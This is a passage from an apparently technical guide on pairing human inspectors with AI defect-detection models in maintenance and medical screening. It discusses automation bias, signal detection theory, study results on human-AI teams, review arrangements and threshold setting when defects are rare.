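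Knowing the model's answer can also make an inspector's errors depend on the model's when they would otherwise have been independent. The most detailed account of this comes from breast screening, not maintenance. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) draw on their study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Earlier studies had concluded that the software helped on average or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by other readers on other cases.

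They suggest several ways in which it could cause a reader to miss a cancer. A reader may search less of the image. A reader may also treat the absence of a mark as evidence that the patient is healthy, although the designers meant the marks only as prompts to look. Or the reader may decide that a borderline feature is not worth recalling the patient for unless the software marks it too. False marks can also take up time that the reader would otherwise have spent searching. Readers don't have to trust the software for this last problem to occur, and Alberdi and colleagues found harmful effects even where readers said they distrusted it. Any of these would lower the recovery share. (A later section gives a recovery share measured in an eddy-current experiment.)

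A similar problem arises when one person inspects the same part twice, because the first result may influence the second, as Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections*. They used eddy-current inspections of a titanium-alloy plate with simulated cracks to compare POD models, including one that allows for correlation between repeats. They still recommend repeated inspections. TWI, a British engineering research organization, had raised the general problem two decades earlier. In its *Industrial Member Report Summary 750/2002*, Wintle, Sanderson and Schneider (2002) warned that the assumptions behind simple detection statistics often fail in practice.

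Statistical Engineering goes further and claims that repeated inspections won't improve the chance of detection. That is too strong, because people sometimes change their answer on a second look, as they did in the Canterbury tests. However, the gain is smaller than multiplication suggests.

Reviewers can make the same mistake as engineers who multiply miss rates. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. An inspector would make the equivalent error by seeing nothing in a blurred image and treating the absence of a model flag as independent confirmation.

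### The best a pair could do

An inspector who reports every faint mark will find more cracks and make more false calls, so neither D nor F on its own shows whether a pair has become better at telling cracked parts from sound ones. Signal detection theory separates that ability from the willingness to report. It assumes that every part yields some amount of evidence for damage, which varies at random along a bell curve, and that cracked parts yield more on average than sound ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It can be calculated as

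d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-call rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 is pure guessing. An observer with a d′ of 3 and a threshold halfway between the two averages is right about 93% of the time.

Suppose the inspector has a sensitivity of d1 and the model d2, and that the random variation in their evidence is independent. A team could add up the evidence, with a weight of a1 for the inspector and a2 for the model. Cracked and sound parts would then differ by a1d1 + a2d2 on average, while the random variation would have a standard deviation of √(a1² + a2²). Dividing one by the other gives the team's sensitivity, which is highest when the weights are proportional to d1 and d2. The ideal is

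d′ team = √(d1² + d2²)

With d1 = 2.2 and d2 = 3, the ideal is about 3.7, and the team would be right about 97% of the time. Dependence between the two sets of evidence lowers this too. If they have correlation ρ, the ideal becomes √((d1² + d2² − 2ρd1d2) / (1 − ρ²)). For ρ = 0.5 this is about 3.1, barely better than the model alone, even if the inspector combines the evidence perfectly.

Bartlett and McCarley measured how close people come to the ideal when the evidence is independent. In three experiments, 113 people recruited at Flinders University in Australia judged which colour was more common in images of random blue and orange dots. The task was hard because the split was close to 52:48. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. The instructions included the 93% figure, and participants learned after every image whether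 they had been right.

The aid raised participants' average d′ by 0.54, and the published differences imply a rise from about 2.2 to about 2.7. Their accuracy rose from about 84% to about 90%. But the aid alone had a d′ of 3, so participants would have done better to copy its answer every time. Even with its help, they detected fewer targets and made slightly more false calls than the aid did alone.

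Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven strategies a team could use. The table gives the difference between the participants' d′ and the d′ each strategy would have produced.

| Strategy | Participants' d′ compared with it |
| --- | --- |
| Weight both sets of evidence ideally | 1.00 lower |
| Weight both sets of evidence equally | 0.92 lower |
| Make the best use of the aid's yes or no | 0.69 lower |
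| Report a target if either person or aid does | 0.46 lower |
| Let whichever is more sensitive decide | 0.29 lower |
| When they disagree, side with the aid 93% of the time, at random | 0.11 lower (not a clear difference) |
| When they disagree, toss a coin | 0.27 higher |

Equal weighting would have come close to the ideal, so the difficulty of calculating the best weights doesn't explain why people failed. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but this made no detectable difference. Awarding points for correct answers also made no detectable difference. Participants became more willing to report a target after the aid signalled one and less willing after it signalled none, but shifted only about half as far as they should have. This is disuse, the rejection of an automated aid's output when it is correct, and in an inspection it would appear as a high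 wrongful dismissal share.

Later experiments found much the same with other tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the result with images of luggage, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that aided performance was closest to the least efficient strategies it tested. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019) concluded that changing how an aid presents its answer is unlikely to help much. In McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2020), people working with an aid were much less efficient than people working in pairs.

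People came close to the ideal with an aid that was barely better than guessing but fell well short of it with a reliable one, according to *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021). A worse aid still doesn't give better results, because the ideal is much lower with a poor aid. If a person can freely overrule the model, buying a more accurate one will probably improve results less than the accuracy figures suggest.

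These tasks leave out much of what inspectors do. In the dot experiments, about half the images were targets and participants got immediate feedback. Real inspectors see few defects and may never learn what they missed, which probably makes it harder for them to judge when to trust a model. But an inspector can also clean the probe or look at the blade from another angle to get evidence the model doesn't have. A shop can use the ideal as an upper limit, but it shouldn't assume that its inspectors will fall short of that limit by the same amount as the participants did.

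### When pairs have beaten both person and model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. A company that compares its assisted inspectors only with unassisted ones can therefore report a real improvement even if its software would perform better alone.

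The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One study in the sample used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks, and two of those tasks show this contrast.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
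| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The reasoning behind D also applies to these accuracy figures. With the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, even if they spoiled none of its correct answers. With the reviews, they must have overturned at least 5% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason to expect losses with a strong AI is that a reviewer has few errors to correct and many correct answers to spoil.

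Human-AI pairs were less accurate than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), as an inspector does when accepting or rejecting a part. Pairs did better when creating things such as text or images, but their gain over the better of the two was not statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation had no significant effect on average.

An inspection manager should apply these results with some care. The experiments varied widely, and most scores give a miss no more weight than a false call. A human-AI pair could so lose accuracy overall and still find more cracks, which many shops would count as a success. The AI systems also date from 2023 or earlier.

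The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract the results. As before, people with AI beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step. The update also excludes the kind of detector that most inspection tools use, so it mainly shows that the problem persists with more capable AI.

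Human-AI teams can do better than the average. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, the human team answered, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either people or AI alone. They passed up a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of cases and switched from their own correct answer to a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7%.

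The tournament favoured human-AI teams because the players were experts and the organizers wrote questions so that people and AI would have different weaknesses. The teams also reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the people nor the AI had it at first. This is less likely in inspection, because when the inspector and the model both miss a crack, they appear to agree that the blade is sound, and nothing prompts a discussion. Agreement also hurt the trivia teams, who passed up correct help more often, 64.5% of the time, when one AI teammate repeated their wrong answer. The AI's stated confidence was little use in settling disagreements, as choosing the more confident side did about as well as chance.

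Dividing the work between the person and the AI may also help. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, each made the whole decision, and the person went last. Only three of the 106 experiments gave them separate parts of the task, and the average gain in those three (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, pairs that divided the work did better, both against people alone and against the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

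A shop could divide the work by accepting the model's flags for the defects it detects best and having inspectors check for the ones it tends to miss. With the Canterbury prototype, the software might have handled tears while inspectors looked for bends. The shop would need m, w and r for each type of defect to decide how to divide them, and a new version of the model could change that division.

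## Choosing who looks first and what each one sees

The recovery share r and the wrongful dismissal share w depend on how a shop arranges the review as well as on who does it. An inspector can review only the model's flags, search every image with the flags visible, or search every image first and see the flags afterwards. The inspector and the model can work separately, with a second person resolving any cases where their results differ. The model can also clear some parts by itself and pass the rest to a person.

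To compare these five arrangements, take the 1,000 cracks from the dependent-errors example in the previous section. The model misses 100 of them. The inspector working alone misses 200, including 70 that the model also misses, and so finds 770 of the 900 cracks that the model flags and 30 of the 100 that it misses. Suppose that the inspector accepts every flag on a crack they would have found anyway, but rejects 30 of the 130 flags on cracks they would have overlooked. Then w = 30/900, or about 0.033.

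The table is based on a few more assumptions. Seeing the flags from the start lowers r from 0.30 to 0.20, and the third person upholds 85% of the correct reports in dispute. In the last row, the parts the model clears contain 20 of the cracks it misses, and the inspector searches the remaining parts before seeing any flags. All these figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | r | w | Cracks found (of 1,000) | Work for people |
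| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review only the flags | 0 | 0.033 | 870 | Judge each flag |
| Search everything with flags visible | 0.20 | 0.033 | 890 | Search every image and judge each flag |
| Search first, then see the flags | 0.30 | 0.033 | 900 | Search every image, then judge the flags that differ |
| Work separately, with a third person to settle differences | 0.26 | 0.022 | 906 | Search every image; a second person judges the differences |
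| Model clears some parts | 0.24 | 0.033 | 894 | Search the parts that remain, then judge the flags that differ |

The model alone would find 900. The model and the inspector together could find at most 930, because both miss the other 70.

The totals are close, and a shop's own figures could easily change their order. For example, if the inspector rejected only 10 correct flags instead of 30, searching with the flags visible would find 910 cracks. The table also leaves out false calls.

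### Reviewing only the flags

This arrangement keeps a person involved with the least work for the inspector. If the model flags 8% of sound parts and damage is rare, the inspector opens fewer than one image in ten. But with r at zero, it makes sense only where false calls are expensive and the shop has good evidence that the model misses very little.

In the typical failure, a cracked part goes back into service without anyone having looked at its image. The paperwork may not show this, because the inspector signs for the whole engine.

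Human supervisors can create the same gap. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, asked practitioners in the chemical industry how they double-check inspections, and they said the supervisor usually looks only at the report sheet. Such a supervisor can question a reported defect but cannot find one that the inspector left out.

Early research on hybrid inspection, in which people and machine vision share the work, also suggests that people should do some of the searching. *Evaluation of best system performance* compared a system in which the computer searched and a person decided with one in which they shared both jobs, and the shared system performed best. The study also tested different settings for reporting defects, and the "risky" setting, which reported them more readily, gave the most accurate results.

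Another study, *A comparison between manual and hybrid methods in parts inspection* (Mital, Govindaraju and Subramani, 1998), found that hybrid inspection took much less time than manual inspection and produced fewer errors. It compared hybrid inspection with unaided people, not with the machine alone. These experiments also used much older machine vision, and Mital and colleagues studied a generic manufacturing task. The results are a reason to test shared searching on engine blades or pipework, but they are weak evidence of how much it would gain there.

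### Searching everything with the flags visible

An inspector who searches every image can find cracks that the model missed. If the model's flags are on the screen from the start, the inspector may find anywhere from none of these cracks to about as many as they would find alone. This arrangement also takes a lot of labour, because the inspector has to search every image and judge every flag.

A full search can gradually turn into a review of the flags. An inspector with 400 images to finish before the end of a shift may study the flagged areas and only glance at the rest. In that case, r falls from the 0.30 the shop expected toward zero.

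The previous section gave reasons why marks on a mammogram can lower r. In a 2004 experiment that Bertović describes, Alberdi and colleagues compared experienced film readers who had such marks with readers who had none. Half of the 60 cases contained a cancer. The software marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, put its marks in the wrong place for 11 and left 9 unmarked. Readers with the software found significantly fewer of the 20 cancers it had marked wrongly or left unmarked than readers without it. Since the software was wrong on two thirds of the cancers, we can't infer from this experiment how often readers would miss cancers in this way with a good model.

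The US Air Force used a version of this arrangement when it introduced a neural network to inspect part of its C-130 transport fleet. The software analysed ultrasonic data from fastener holes. In rare cases, certain severe combinations of structure and fastener caused false calls. Inspectors therefore reviewed the raw data along with the software's results, and they were trained in what to look for in the B-scan, a cross-section of the material built from ultrasonic echoes.

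That review was meant to clear false calls, and an inspector who understands why the software makes them is well placed to do it. But if an inspector opens the B-scan only when the software has called a crack, the review can't find the cracks the software missed, so r is zero even though the procedure includes a review of raw data. A shop that copies the C-130 approach should therefore specify whether inspectors also examine holes the software has passed.

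### When the first reader is good

The first reader can also be a person. Bertović tested what happens when one person checks another's report, looking for social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort on a shared task than when working alone. The 55 people in her analysis were 40 NDT trainees, nine trainers and six researchers. Each received 20 ultrasonic images of a copper canister component, with 37 indications to find and size, and a report supposedly from a partner. The indications in that report were also marked on the images.

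Bertović had put 13 errors into the report. It left out three indications, gave the wrong size for eight and included two false alarms. She told only one of the two groups that the partner had years of experience with ultrasonic testing, and she expected that group to check less carefully.

That did not happen. The two groups didn't differ clearly in how they rated the partner, and only five participants rated the partner's performance above their own. Across both groups, the checkers detected more indications than the report contained and made fewer false alarms. They also sized a larger share of indications correctly, but made no fewer sizing errors than the report. Bertović suggests that the checkers were compensating for a partner who was visibly doing a poor job.

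The result does not establish that double-checking works or that worries about loafing are exaggerated, because the checkers soon had good reason to distrust their partner's report, whatever they had heard about the partner's experience. The partner had found only about 92% of the indications and sized about 78% correctly, and the report contained 13 errors in 20 images. Bertović acknowledges that a more reliable partner might have led the checkers to check less diligently.

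A good model would give inspectors very few such warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that one part in 100 is cracked and the model misses 2% of the cracks. Then one part in 5,000 has a crack that the model missed. An inspector who checks 200 parts a day would meet one about every 25 working days, and might not notice it. On most days, even a careful search would find nothing the model had missed.

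Bertović cites a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which students checked transcripts for errors. They made more mistakes when they thought they were working with a reliable partner or computer than when they worked alone or with an unreliable one. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect a smaller share of defects at each stage of reinspection. This is probably because each stage leaves fewer defects for the next. The students' task was simple, and neither piece of evidence comes from safety-critical maintenance, but both suggest that r will be lower after a good first reader than after a bad one.

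Inspectors may not expect much from a second look. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find indications that another inspector had missed.

### Searching first, then seeing the flags

If the inspector searches every image and records an answer before any flags appear, the flags can't draw attention away from the rest of the image. The recovery share is then whatever the inspector would find alone among the model's misses, or 0.30 in the example. The software should save the first answer and require a reason for any change. Otherwise an inspector may quietly withdraw a correct finding because the model did not flag it, which lowers r again. (A later section considers whether this order of work also reduces deference.)

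An inspector who has already reported a crack doesn't need to judge the model's flag on it. The inspector can wrongly reject only flags on cracks they overlooked, so w is the share of flagged cracks they overlook multiplied by the share of those flags they then reject. In the example this is 130/900 × 30/130, which again gives 0.033.

The typical failure is that the inspector defends the first answer, because accepting a flag on a blade they have just called sound means admitting a miss. If this makes the inspector reject 40 correct flags instead of 30, the shop finds 890 cracks, the same as when the flags are visible from the start. A shop should measure w again after changing the order of work, because a change in w can cancel the gain from r.

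The inspector may also search less carefully because they know the model will look afterwards. Bertović tested this in another experiment, using a human partner instead of a model. Twenty-nine people, 23 of them trainees, evaluated the same 20 ultrasonic images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would do the task after them. Their detection and sizing did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Each time, they missed about one important indication on average and sized five or six incorrectly.

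This is mildly reassuring, particularly because the participants were anonymous, which usually encourages loafing. However, the task was new to them and took only about an hour, and they may have done it the same way both times out of habit. The result may not hold for an inspector who has worked ahead of a reliable model for two years.

Evidence on when to show reviewers an AI's suggestions comes from sleep medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. They saw the AI's suggestions either from the start or after they had scored the recording themselves. They counted the disruptions better when they saw the suggestions afterward, but they took longer, and most preferred to have help from the start.

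Each condition used a different patient's recording, which makes the comparison less reliable. The AI's recall was 75% and 82% on the two recordings where its help came from the start, and 85% and 95% on the two where help came afterwards, so some of the improvement could come from the AI doing better on those recordings. The extra time is easier to believe, since the scorers had to finish their own work and then go through the AI's suggestions. A maintenance shop that has inspectors work in this order should also allow for the extra time.

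### Working separately, with a third person to settle differences

Inspectors who search first still have to judge their own mistakes. A shop can avoid that by having the inspector and the model work separately and sending every disagreement to another person. The recovery share is then the share of the model's misses that the inspector finds, multiplied by the share of those findings that the other person upholds. In the example, only the model found 130 cracks and only the inspector found 30, so the other person has to uphold at least 130 of these 160 to match the model working alone.

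In nuclear plants, two teams independently analyse the same eddy-current data from steam-generator tubes, which separate reactor coolant from the water that becomes steam. Resolution analysts settle the teams' differences. Automated analysis software can do the work of one team. If the software tends to miss different signals from those the human analysts miss, the plant may gain more from it than from a second team with the same training. If both teams used the same software, they would lose much of the benefit of working separately.

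The resolution analysts see only the disagreements, so a crack that both teams miss never reaches them. Both teams could miss a crack because of a bad scan or a shared setting, such as a filter that removes weak signals.

The third person must also handle many false reports. Suppose a shop inspects 10,000 sound parts and 100 cracked ones. The model flags 8% of the sound parts, and the inspector independently reports 2% of them. They disagree about 968 sound parts and, at the rates in the example, 16 cracked ones, so about one dispute in 60 involves a real crack. The third person may start to dismiss disputes almost automatically, which is the typical failure of this arrangement and affects both r and w.

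Independence is also hard to maintain between people. A German nuclear safety standard requires the plant owner and the authorized inspector to perform and evaluate separate manual ultrasonic tests on components of the primary circuit, which carries the reactor coolant. The two inspectors work without seeing each other's results, then discuss them until they agree closely enough. Bertović notes that they often know each other and are likely to know what the last inspection found. For mechanised inspections, a second evaluation is optional, and someone who reevaluates the data because of a critical defect may see the first results. Swedish nuclear plants are not officially required to use a second inspector, and one inspector typically consults another when they want advice or when a failure could have serious consequences. These accounts date from 2014 and 2015, so practice may have changed.

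Bertović recommends that the second inspector should know neither who did the first inspection nor what they found. This applies even when someone has found a critical defect and wants a second opinion, because knowing about it would also affect what the second inspector expects to see. When an inspector and a model disagree, a shop could apply the same principle by hiding which report came from the software from the third person who reviews the dispute. That person would then have to judge the crack from the image and could not favour a trusted colleague or a computer.

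Putting two people in front of the same screen is not a substitute for having each person review separately. In a flight-simulation study that Bertović cites, two-person crews were no better than people working alone at avoiding errors when the automation gave a wrong cue or no cue.

### Three levels of automation for composite parts

Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, tested several models on two carbon-fibre parts of the kind used in aircraft. The manufacturer had created 36 defects in the parts by embedding small pieces of plastic film between the layers. A robot moved an ultrasonic probe over the parts, and three models analysed different views of the data. An autoencoder, trained only on defect-free material, looked for unusual cross-sections. Faster R-CNN searched a view from above,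 and a slower model, 3-DUSSS, analysed the full volume.

At the first level of automation, an operator reviews all the data with the models' suggestions. At the second, the system accepts a defect if the two faster models agree on it, and the operator decides only where they disagree. At the third, 3-DUSSS decides those cases and the operator supervises. The table shows the combined results for the two parts.

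| System | Defects missed (of 36) | False flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder alone | 3 | 7 |
| Faster R-CNN alone | 0 | 4 |
| 3-DUSSS alone | 0 | 9 |
| All three, at the third level | 0 | 0 |

Tunukovic and colleagues report that combining models improved the F1 score by up to 17.2%. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The 17.2% matches the difference between 1 and 0.828, the lowest score of any single model on either part. The gain over the best single model was 4.0 percentage points on one part and 7.7 on the other. Faster R-CNN found every defect by itself, so the combination improved on it by removing four false flags.

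None of these results measures a human reviewer. At the second level, the two faster models agreed on 33 defects and disagreed about 14 areas, three real defects and 11 false flags. The paper reports no missed defects at this level, which assumes that the operator would judge all three real ones correctly. If the operator dismissed one of them, the total would fall to 35 of 36, fewer than Faster R-CNN found alone. The study shows how a shop could reduce an operator's work to 14 decisions, but it does not estimate w.

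It also provides no measured saving in human time. The third level took 94 seconds to analyse one part and 57 seconds for the other, but nobody timed an inspector on the same data. Tunukovic and colleagues compare these times with a typical industry figure of 40 minutes for a part about twice as large.

At the second and third levels, no one automatically examines an area that both faster models pass. This caused no missed defects in the test, but the test included only 36 defects, so the true rate of joint misses could be as high as 8% (the upper 95% limit). Embedded film is also an imperfect substitute for natural defects such as porosity, which the study did not include.

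The two faster models also share a weakness, because both work on data from which an automated step has removed the echo from the part's back wall. The autoencoder missed two defects close to that wall, because their echoes nearly merged with the wall's and the step could remove part of their signal. Faster R-CNN found both. If the step removed a weaker echo completely, both models would report nothing, and there would be no disagreement for the operator or 3-DUSSS to settle.

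### Letting the model clear some parts

Letting the model clear the parts it scores as safest saves the most inspection time, but inspectors never open those parts and so cannot find any cracks in them. In the opening example, the cleared parts contain 20 cracks, of which the inspector would have found about six. If the model cleared half of the parts, the shop would halve its searching and miss about six more cracks in 1,000. The actual loss might be smaller, because cracks that the model scores very low may also be hard for people to see.

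A sensible design sends inspectors the parts that the model has no good basis for judging. The C-130 software, for example, highlighted data in which the signal from a hole was too weak or cut off to judge properly. Without such a check, a model could clear a part because a blurred image got a low damage score. This is the typical failure of the arrangement, and it can continue for a long time because inspectors never see the cleared images.

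The best evidence for using AI to direct people's effort comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening that used AI to choose whether one or two radiologists read each examination and to help them detect cancers. Interim results showed that the AI-supported screening reduced screen-reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

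*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. They address what the readers missed, which inspection studies can rarely determine. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the woman's next screening, or within two years of her last one.

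| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher in the AI group, and the upper limit of the interval was within that margin. Because the interval includes 1, the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. The AI both assigned the readers and assisted them, so the trial can't separate the effects of these two roles.

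MASAI is much stronger evidence than the maintenance studies in this section, because it measured working radiologists on real cases and then waited to see what they had missed. But it doesn't give an inspection manager direct evidence for automatic clearance, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group. The saving came from using one reader instead of two when the AI rated the risk as low.

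Many maintenance shops have only one inspector per part. Letting the model clear parts there would cut the number of human readings from one to zero, which MASAI did not test. A crack that grows between inspections may also cause an accident before anyone counts it as a miss. The closest equivalent to MASAI would be to keep one inspector on every part and use the model to choose which parts get a second. This would add labour for a shop that now uses one inspector, but the extra work would go to the parts the model rates as most likely to be defective.

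## Setting the threshold when defects are rare

A shop can usually change the score at which a model flags an area. Lowering this threshold makes the model flag more defects, but also more sound areas. When defects are rare, nearly all the extra flags are false, and clearing them can make inspectors worse at recognizing the few real defects.

### One model at two thresholds

Suppose a model processes 10,000 images, 20 of which show a defect, and an inspector reviews only the images it flags, spending six seconds on each. At the higher of two thresholds, the model finds 90% of the defects and flags 5% of the clean images. At the lower one, it finds 98% of the defects and flags 20% of the clean images. All the figures in the table are illustrative, including the rise in the wrongful dismissal share.

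| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects flagged (of 20, on average) | 18 | 19.6 |
| Clean images flagged | 499 | 1,996 |
| Total flags | 517 | 2,016 |
| Share of flags that are real | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Review time | 52 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Wrongful dismissal share (w) | 5% | 15% |
| Defects found after review | 85.5% | 83.3% |

The model finds more defects at the lower threshold, but the shop finds slightly fewer. If w had stayed at 5%, the shop would have found 93.1% of the defects. Once w passes about 13%, the shop finds fewer defects at the lower threshold than at the higher one.

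The share of flags that are real (precision) depends heavily on how common defects are:

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of images that show a defect, H is the model's detection rate and f is the share of clean images it flags. With p = 0.002, precision at the higher threshold is 3.5%. In a sales demonstration where half the images show defects, the same model at the same threshold would have 95% precision.

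Defects can be this rare in practice. After a hollow fan blade broke in flight in 2018, Pratt & Whitney reviewed its records for 9,606 such blades, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021). By January 2023 the company knew of at least 20 cracked blades of this type, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a later failure. Inspection or laboratory examination had found 17 of them, and the other three had broken off in service. The 20 known cases equal roughly 0.2% of 9,606, although some cracks may remain undiscovered.

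The extra labour is rarely a good reason to keep the threshold high. In the example, lowering it adds about 1,500 flags and 1.6 flagged defects, which is about an hour and a half of review per extra defect. A shop that inspects turbine disks would readily accept that. Whether it should lower the threshold therefore depends mostly on how much w rises, which a supplier can't determine from the model's test results.

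At the lower threshold, the inspector in the example works for longer, and a smaller share of the items they review are real defects. Either change could raise w. Psychologists have studied the two changes separately, and each needs a different remedy.

### Time on the task

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as a monitoring task goes on. Norman Mackworth measured it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after wartime concern that British radar operators were missing submarines. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours, in small steps, one a second. They had to report each double step, which happened twelve times every half-hour. Most of the decline came early, with participants missing about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that.

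The effect is probably weaker for inspectors, because a crack stays on the screen for as long as they want to look, whereas the double step was over in a moment. Inspectors also usually set their own pace and move between jobs.

The evidence from aviation on how inspection length affects detection is inconclusive. The NTSB's *Uncontained Engine Failure, Delta Air Lines Flight 1288* (1998) cites an eddy-current study on airframe skin panels that found no relationship between how long an inspection lasted and the chance of detecting a defect. The board concluded that the length of inspections and rest periods may affect inspectors, but that nobody had studied this adequately in aviation. It asked the FAA to find out how long an inspector can work before performance falls.

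The eddy-current result doesn't prove that long sessions are harmless for flag review. Clearing 2,016 flags at six seconds each is much more like watching Mackworth's dial than like inspecting an aircraft, where the inspector moves a probe, changes position and stops to interpret signals.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, and varied only how often a tool was present.

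| Share of pictures with a tool | Share of tools missed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, people gave up searching sooner and became less willing to report one. In a 2007 follow-up with X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe and colleagues found that people could still tell bags with weapons from those without about as well. But they demanded more evidence before saying yes, so they missed more weapons and made fewer false calls.

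Demanding more evidence is sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. Signal detection theory gives the best rule, which is to report a defect if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a defective part as from a sound one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false call / cost of a miss)

For an inspector who reviews flags, p is the share of flags that are correct. If both errors are equally serious, β is about 28 at the example's higher threshold and 102 at the lower one. An inspector who follows this rule, with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and evidence independent of the model's score, would reject 35% of the correct flags at the higher threshold and 52% at the lower one.

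If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false call, the same inspector should reject only about 1% of the correct flags, or less, but would send about 190 sound parts for another test at the higher threshold and 460 at the lower. A shop that judges its inspectors by overall accuracy, or complains about every unnecessary test, encourages them to reject too many flags.

Training doesn't remove the effect in radiology. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms into a screening clinic's normal work over several months. Half of the added cases showed cancer, but cancer remained rare in the clinic's work overall. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers in the clinic, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer.

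No study has measured this effect as directly in NDT inspectors. It probably applies to them too, because they also make repeated yes-or-no judgements and seldom see a real defect. Its size could be quite different, since many inspectors can reinspect a doubtful part on the spot with another method.

A model changes how common defects are in the images a reviewer checks. In the example, one image in 500 shows a defect. Among flagged images, the rate is one in 29 at the higher threshold and one in 103 at the lower. Among unflagged images, it is only about one in 4,700 at the higher threshold and one in 20,000 at the lower. Low prevalence should therefore impair the review of flagged images less than it impairs a search of all the images without a model, and it should impair a search of the unflagged images more.

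A shop can tell the two effects apart by checking when its inspectors reject correct flags. Shorter sessions may help if these errors cluster late in a session, but an inspector who makes just as many in the first ten minutes as in the last ten probably needs some other change.

### Repeated false alarms

An inspector may also stop trusting the tool. This is separate from the low-prevalence effect, because an inspector can believe that cracks are common and still think that this model's flags are worthless. The resulting disuse can outlast its cause. If a shop raises the threshold after a first month with too many false alarms, its inspectors may still dismiss flags after a glance.

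In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that repair companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Predictive maintenance software usually uses sensor readings to predict failures, so its users face a slightly different task from inspectors who review images. The article is evidence that false alerts worry the industry, but it doesn't measure how many correct alerts technicians reject.

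False alarms don't always have this effect on trained people. In a 2009 study of 495 collision warnings at US air traffic control centres, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found that 45% were false. Controllers at the centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they were ignoring true ones. This is encouraging, but more than half of those warnings were real, whereas in the flag example between 96% and 99% are false. The controllers could also check a warning against the aircraft's tracks, which is easier than deciding whether a faint line in a photograph is a crack.

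Inspectors often learn what causes false flags, such as glare on a row of rivets, and can then clear them quickly and correctly. But they may also clear a real crack that looks like one of these familiar causes.

### Three missed cracks

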